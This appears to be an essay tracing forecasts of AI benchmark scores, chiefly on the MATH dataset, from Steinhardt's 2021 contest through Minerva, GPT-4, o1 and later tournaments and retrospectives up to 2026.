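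The MMLU error doesn't depend on the deadline. According to the dates in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, only about ten weeks after entries closed. That was already above the median forecast for June 2022. Another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022.

The deadline shows that a single median was a poor way to describe the MATH question. Records on a test like this jump when a laboratory with a large model decides to work on it and publish. A sensible forecast for June 2022 would have put one lump of probability at 6.9%, in case nobody published anything better, and spread the rest widely over higher scores, in case somebody did. Hypermind's form didn't let forecasters enter such a distribution. In his comment on the review, Lifland said the feature he had missed was the ability to combine several distributions.

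### Could anyone have done better?

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Steinhardt's review that the forecasts should have been much wider. He pointed out that researchers had tested only a few models and methods on MATH by then. After so few attempts, a low score is weak evidence of how well the next one will do. Evans also expected progress in mathematics to come in jumps, because a model that becomes reliable at basic arithmetic or algebra can suddenly solve many problems that depend on it. He thought even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was saying this in hindsight.

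Forecasters could also have looked at how scores on earlier tests had changed. Evans's example was LAMBADA, in which a model must guess a missing word that people can work out only from the wider passage. Two of the models in *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) scored zero. According to Evans, the best score on the test rose from 7.3% in that paper to 49% within a year. Scores on MATH rose similarly, over a slightly longer period.

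A base rate is the frequency of an outcome across many similar cases, so one well-chosen example can't establish it. A broader collection of cases was available in *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on how to test language models, which came out four months before the contest. It charts progress on a range of popular tests and notes that models once took decades to pass estimates of human performance, but routinely did so within a few years on newer tests. Steinhardt's group used the same chart in July 2022 for its own forecasts and saw a pattern of huge early gains followed by slower ones.

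Lifland accepted the criticism. He wrote that he had given too little weight to how fast models had improved on new language tests. He cited SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models passed the human score in about a year and a half. He had also underestimated how many easy improvements were left for the researchers whom GPT-3 had drawn to the field.

One weakness of the base rate is that tests tend to become popular partly because models make progress on them. Scores on adversarial CIFAR-10, which was in the same contest, barely changed. Forecasters in 2021 could have seen from the history of earlier tests that a jump on MATH was a real possibility. A well-informed forecast would have given it perhaps one chance in five or ten, but that history could not have justified expecting a score of 50%.

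### How much to conclude from it

One person who had bet publicly against rapid AI progress, with MATH as one of the conditions, drew a different conclusion from Minerva's result. He mainly concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought, and that language models were not much better at mathematics than he had expected. He had relied on the MATH paper's description of the problems as difficult, but when he downloaded the dataset after Minerva, he found that many needed only simple substitution or evaluation. He also noticed that the old record belonged to a model as small as GPT-2.

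His opponent in the exchange replied that this was a reason to expect faster progress. If better prompts and cleaner data could bring out so much ability, existing models must already have had it, and people had underestimated them. The davinci-002 score supports this reply. Both may be right about MATH, since the test could be easier than people thought and the models more capable. But anyone who dismissed MATH as too easy would still have to explain the error on MMLU.

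Another reader argued that, since all the forecasts had underestimated progress, people should expect human-level AI sooner as well. The robustness forecast had in fact overestimated it. Lifland warned against changing one's mind too much over so few data points. He cited an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, which had found weak signs that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. This appears to be the July 2021 analysis that Open Philanthropy, which funded Steinhardt's contest, later described as covering 64 questions and reaching no firm conclusion.

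Lifland considered MATH and MMLU more relevant to human-level AI than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh the earlier findings. That seems fair. Four results from one year, two of them driven by the same advances in language models, are good evidence that forecasters had underestimated language models on written exams, but much weaker evidence about AI progress as a whole.

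Lifland's own revisions followed this pattern. In his retrospective, he moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. His median for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, moved only from around 2060 to around 2050, and MATH was just one of his reasons for that change.

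## Later forecasts and scores, 2022 to 2026

Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023 on July 17, 2022, less than three weeks after Minerva's result showed how low the 2021 forecasts were. He and his research group used several approaches to the question.

They began by listing changes that could raise Minerva's score. The most promising was a better way of choosing among sampled answers, since the 62B model often wrote a correct solution that voting failed to select. PaLM had also trained on too little text for its size, judging by DeepMind's Chinchilla. Steinhardt thought fixing this would help about as much as making the model four times bigger. Going from 62B to 540B parameters, a factor of 8.7, had added about 7 points, so he estimated that the fix would add 4. If Google or another large organization tried again, his median forecast was a gain of 21 points, which would raise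 the record to 71%.

The group also looked at the pace so far, which Steinhardt put at 2.9 points a month. At that pace the record would reach 85% by June 2023. Scores on other tests had often jumped and then slowed, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace and again got 71%. The 60% was a guess, so the agreement is only weak support for the forecast. But it was close to the actual result, with the record rising by 19.3 points over the year, about 55% of the earlier pace.

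Steinhardt then estimated the chance of no progress at all. He counted six language models that had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of a year without one is:

e^(−1.7) ≈ 18%

For papers aimed at mathematics, he guessed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing neither. But a slow year for one would probably be a slow year for the other, and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH, so he settled on 12%. His forecast therefore put some probability near the existing record, which the 2021 entry form had made hard to do.

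Steinhardt combined these estimates by judgment. He leaned upward because he had underestimated progress before and the Metaculus median was 74%. His final median was 73%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%. Hypermind's median at the time was 64.1%.

### Which score counted

The official result was 69.6%, from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* in May 2023. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4, had it write 1,860 solutions to each problem and took a majority vote. The result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. His median was 3.4 points too high, Metaculus's was 4.4 points too high, and Hypermind's July median was 5.5 points too low.

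The same paper reports a higher score, 78.2%, which the researchers got by replacing voting with a second model that estimated the probability that each step of a solution was correct. They paid people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and trained this model on about 800,000 of these labels. For each solution, they multiplied the probabilities for all the steps. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%, while a single step at 10% limits the product to at most 10%. They then submitted the solution with the highest product.

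The labelling project needed more problems than MATH's training set had, so the researchers moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training data and tested on the other 500. The judge model had not seen those 500, but the contest rules banned any training on test problems, so Steinhardt disqualified the resulting score of 78.2%. That left 69.6% as the score that counted, slightly below what he and Metaculus had forecast. If he had accepted the 78.2%, both forecasts would have been too low, and Hypermind's median would have been 14 points too low.

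The 69.6% score also comes from those 500 problems. With so few, chance alone could move the score by about four points either way, so any ranking of median forecasts that missed by three to six points is uncertain.

In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The score came too late for the June deadline, but readers of Steinhardt's review argued about whether such scores should count in later years. One reader, who had helped collect the human scores in the MATH paper, objected that a short script can solve many AIME problems by trying 1,000 possible answers, so a score with code no longer measures problem solving. Another replied that a neural network could in theory contain its own calculator. The first reader answered that exams ban calculators but allow mental arithmetic.

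The objection seems right for this test, since the six students in 2021 had no calculators either. But it meant that the best score on MATH that August was 69.6%, 78.2% or 84.3%, depending on the rules.

### Steinhardt's reasons and his ranking

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt compared his list of possible gains with his best guess at what had produced the new score.

| Change | His 2022 estimate, in points | His 2023 estimate of the actual gain |
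|---|---|---|
| Better selection than majority voting | 8, up to 25 | About 10, disqualified |
| More mathematical training data | About 5 | −1, because OpenAI used less |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | Not on the list | 2 |

He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. OpenAI's mathematical training used about 3 billion tokens, compared with 26 billion for the largest Minerva model, though OpenAI filtered its text more strictly.

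The right-hand column is much less certain than the forecast's overall accuracy. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. The qualifying gains add up to 18 points, while the record rose by 19.3. The largest qualifying gain, 8 points for chain of thought, comes from a step in which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on its own correct solutions. They wrote that they intended this only to teach the model a format, with each step on a new line. Steinhardt thought it had also improved accuracy, because similar training had raised another model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%.

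Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself highest, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters (generalists with a strong measured record) from a separate tournament. He ranked Hypermind last because of its MMLU forecast, though he said it had done well on MATH. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining Minerva's answers on science subjects with Chinchilla's on everything else would already give 74.2%. A participant in the contest suggested that Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI and that seeing the current record on the page may have pulled their forecasts down.

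The middle of the ranking is uncertain. The tournament had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt judged its forecasts against what Metaculus, which he was also ranking, expected for 2024 as of August 2023. He also changed his mind about experts. A year earlier, he had thought they were worse than the forecasters, but he now suspected that they did better when they wrote down numbers than when they talked informally. That is plausible, but it rests on two tests and an informal memory of earlier conversations.

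### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then forecast again.

In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering, so they gave only a 5% chance of a gain of more than about five points. Steinhardt attributed this to their failure to foresee Minerva, but acknowledged that some may have run out of time. The experts' first-round forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva's result. By the final round, the experts' median was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own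 forecast for 2024. One participant cited the 2021 contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

The warning did not go far enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers report how much probability each group had given to the outcomes on four AI questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
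| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results came out higher than forecast, and the superforecasters had given them an average probability of less than 10%. One outcome that a group thought 21% likely would be only weak evidence of poor forecasting. The four together are stronger evidence, but they count for less than four independent errors because better language models helped with all of them. The olympiad result, in July 2025, also came eight years before the median date Lifland had revised his forecast to after Minerva.

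Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, most of which had nothing to do with AI, the experts lost their advantage and were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

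Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. To apply the rule to MATH, a forecaster would have had to choose which trend to continue. Steinhardt's rate of 2.9 points a month would have put the record above 100% before the end of 2023, while the 2021 trend in model size led to a figure of 10^35 parameters.

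### MATH reaches its ceiling

In December 2021, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the record at the end of 2024. The question resolved at 94.8%. The final community forecast was 95%, but this shows little foresight because OpenAI had already published a score of 94.8% in September 2024. In 2021, the Hypermind crowd had expected 31% by June 2024.

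The 94.8% score came from o1, a model that OpenAI trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 60.3%, with each model giving one answer per problem. OpenAI credited o1's reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens what works. Reinforcement learning fits the MATH paper's call for new methods better than anything in Minerva did. But OpenAI also found that o1 improved smoothly with more computing power, both in training and while answering, so scaling still mattered in a different form.

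Scores from these years do not all come from the same problems:

| Model | Score | Problems | Answers per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 540B, 2022 | 50.3% | Full test, 5,000 | 64, majority vote |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4, 2023 | 69.6% | 500 | 1,860, majority vote |
| o1, 2024 | 94.8% | MATH-500 | 1 |
| o3 (high), 2025 | 98.1% | MATH-500 | Not stated |
| o4-mini (high), 2025 | 98.2% | MATH-500 | Not stated |

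MATH-500 is the set of problems that OpenAI's researchers held back for testing in 2023. They picked the problems at random, and the mix of subjects and difficulty matches the full test, so a MATH-500 score is a fair but noisier estimate of a full-test score. According to a note in *simple evals*, OpenAI's public collection of testing code and results, the company has used this subset for o1 and every model since.

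The two highest scores come from CodeSOTA's *Math benchmarks*, a leaderboard of published results, in entries dated March 2026. A score of 98.2% means about nine wrong answers out of 500, and the two models differ by half a problem. The subset can no longer rank the best models because there is so little room left for improvement and at least one model's training text contains copies of many MATH-500 problems. OpenAI describes some of its older tests as saturated and says it reports them only for completeness.

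Epoch AI instead reported scores on the level 5 problems, because the best models had not yet saturated them when it chose the subset. A model should score lower on these problems than on the full test. Epoch also uses another language model to check whether an answer matches the official one, which is more flexible than the original exact match. Both differences would distort a comparison with Minerva, though they matter little for a model scoring near 100%.

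OpenAI had already moved on to the AIME by September 2024. On that year's exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers per problem raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. Forecasters also lost interest in MATH. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which continued Steinhardt's yearly question, closed in June 2025 and still had no official result that October.

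### Do forecasters keep underestimating AI?

An earlier set of questions suggests that raising all forecasts to correct for underestimates would have been a mistake. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasts about AI from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias in either direction. The forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, as forecasters had with MATH, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

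Prieto questioned how relevant some of the other questions were, including a group about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI training. The forecasts were also poor overall, scoring only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over all the possible answers. So the review is evidence against a general bias in forecasts about AI, but not against the bias on benchmarks.

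Three years after Minerva, one group of forecasters came close even on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict several scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported that their median forecast was 40% for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard math problems with checkable answers, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual).

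The FrontierMath result involved some luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median made afterward was about 10% above it. The survey's scorer had expected more than 50% and concluded that he had read too much into o3's jump. Someone who expected another leap because of Minerva could easily have made the same mistake.

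The respondents did judge their uncertainty about FrontierMath well, as about 77% of their 80% intervals contained the result. They were an unusual group of forecasters. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated the combined revenue of three leading AI companies by almost half, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

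The following year most forecasts were too low again. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he had been more optimistic than most of his forecasting panel. Yet the AI Digest's respondents had expected a higher score than he did, and a year sooner.

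Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He chose which forecasts to compare, so they are not a systematic sample. They include some that held up, such as the common expectation that AI would have little visible effect on employment or economic output by 2026. His own revenue forecast may prove too high.

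The largest error Todd describes concerns research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd traced his errors partly to uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He had often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of only two points, although it is proportionally as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

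The same correction makes a large difference to the MATH paper's extrapolation. GPT-2's score rose from 5.4% to 6.9% as its size grew 15-fold, which is a factor of about 1.23 for each tenfold increase in size. If that ratio had held, instead of the gain in points, the calculation would have been:

log(40 / 6.9) / log(1.23) ≈ 8.4 steps

1.5 × 10^9 parameters × 10^8.4 ≈ 4 × 10^17 parameters

This removes more than 17 of the 35 orders of magnitude, but the model would still be over six million times the size of Minerva 62B, which had passed 40% in 2022.
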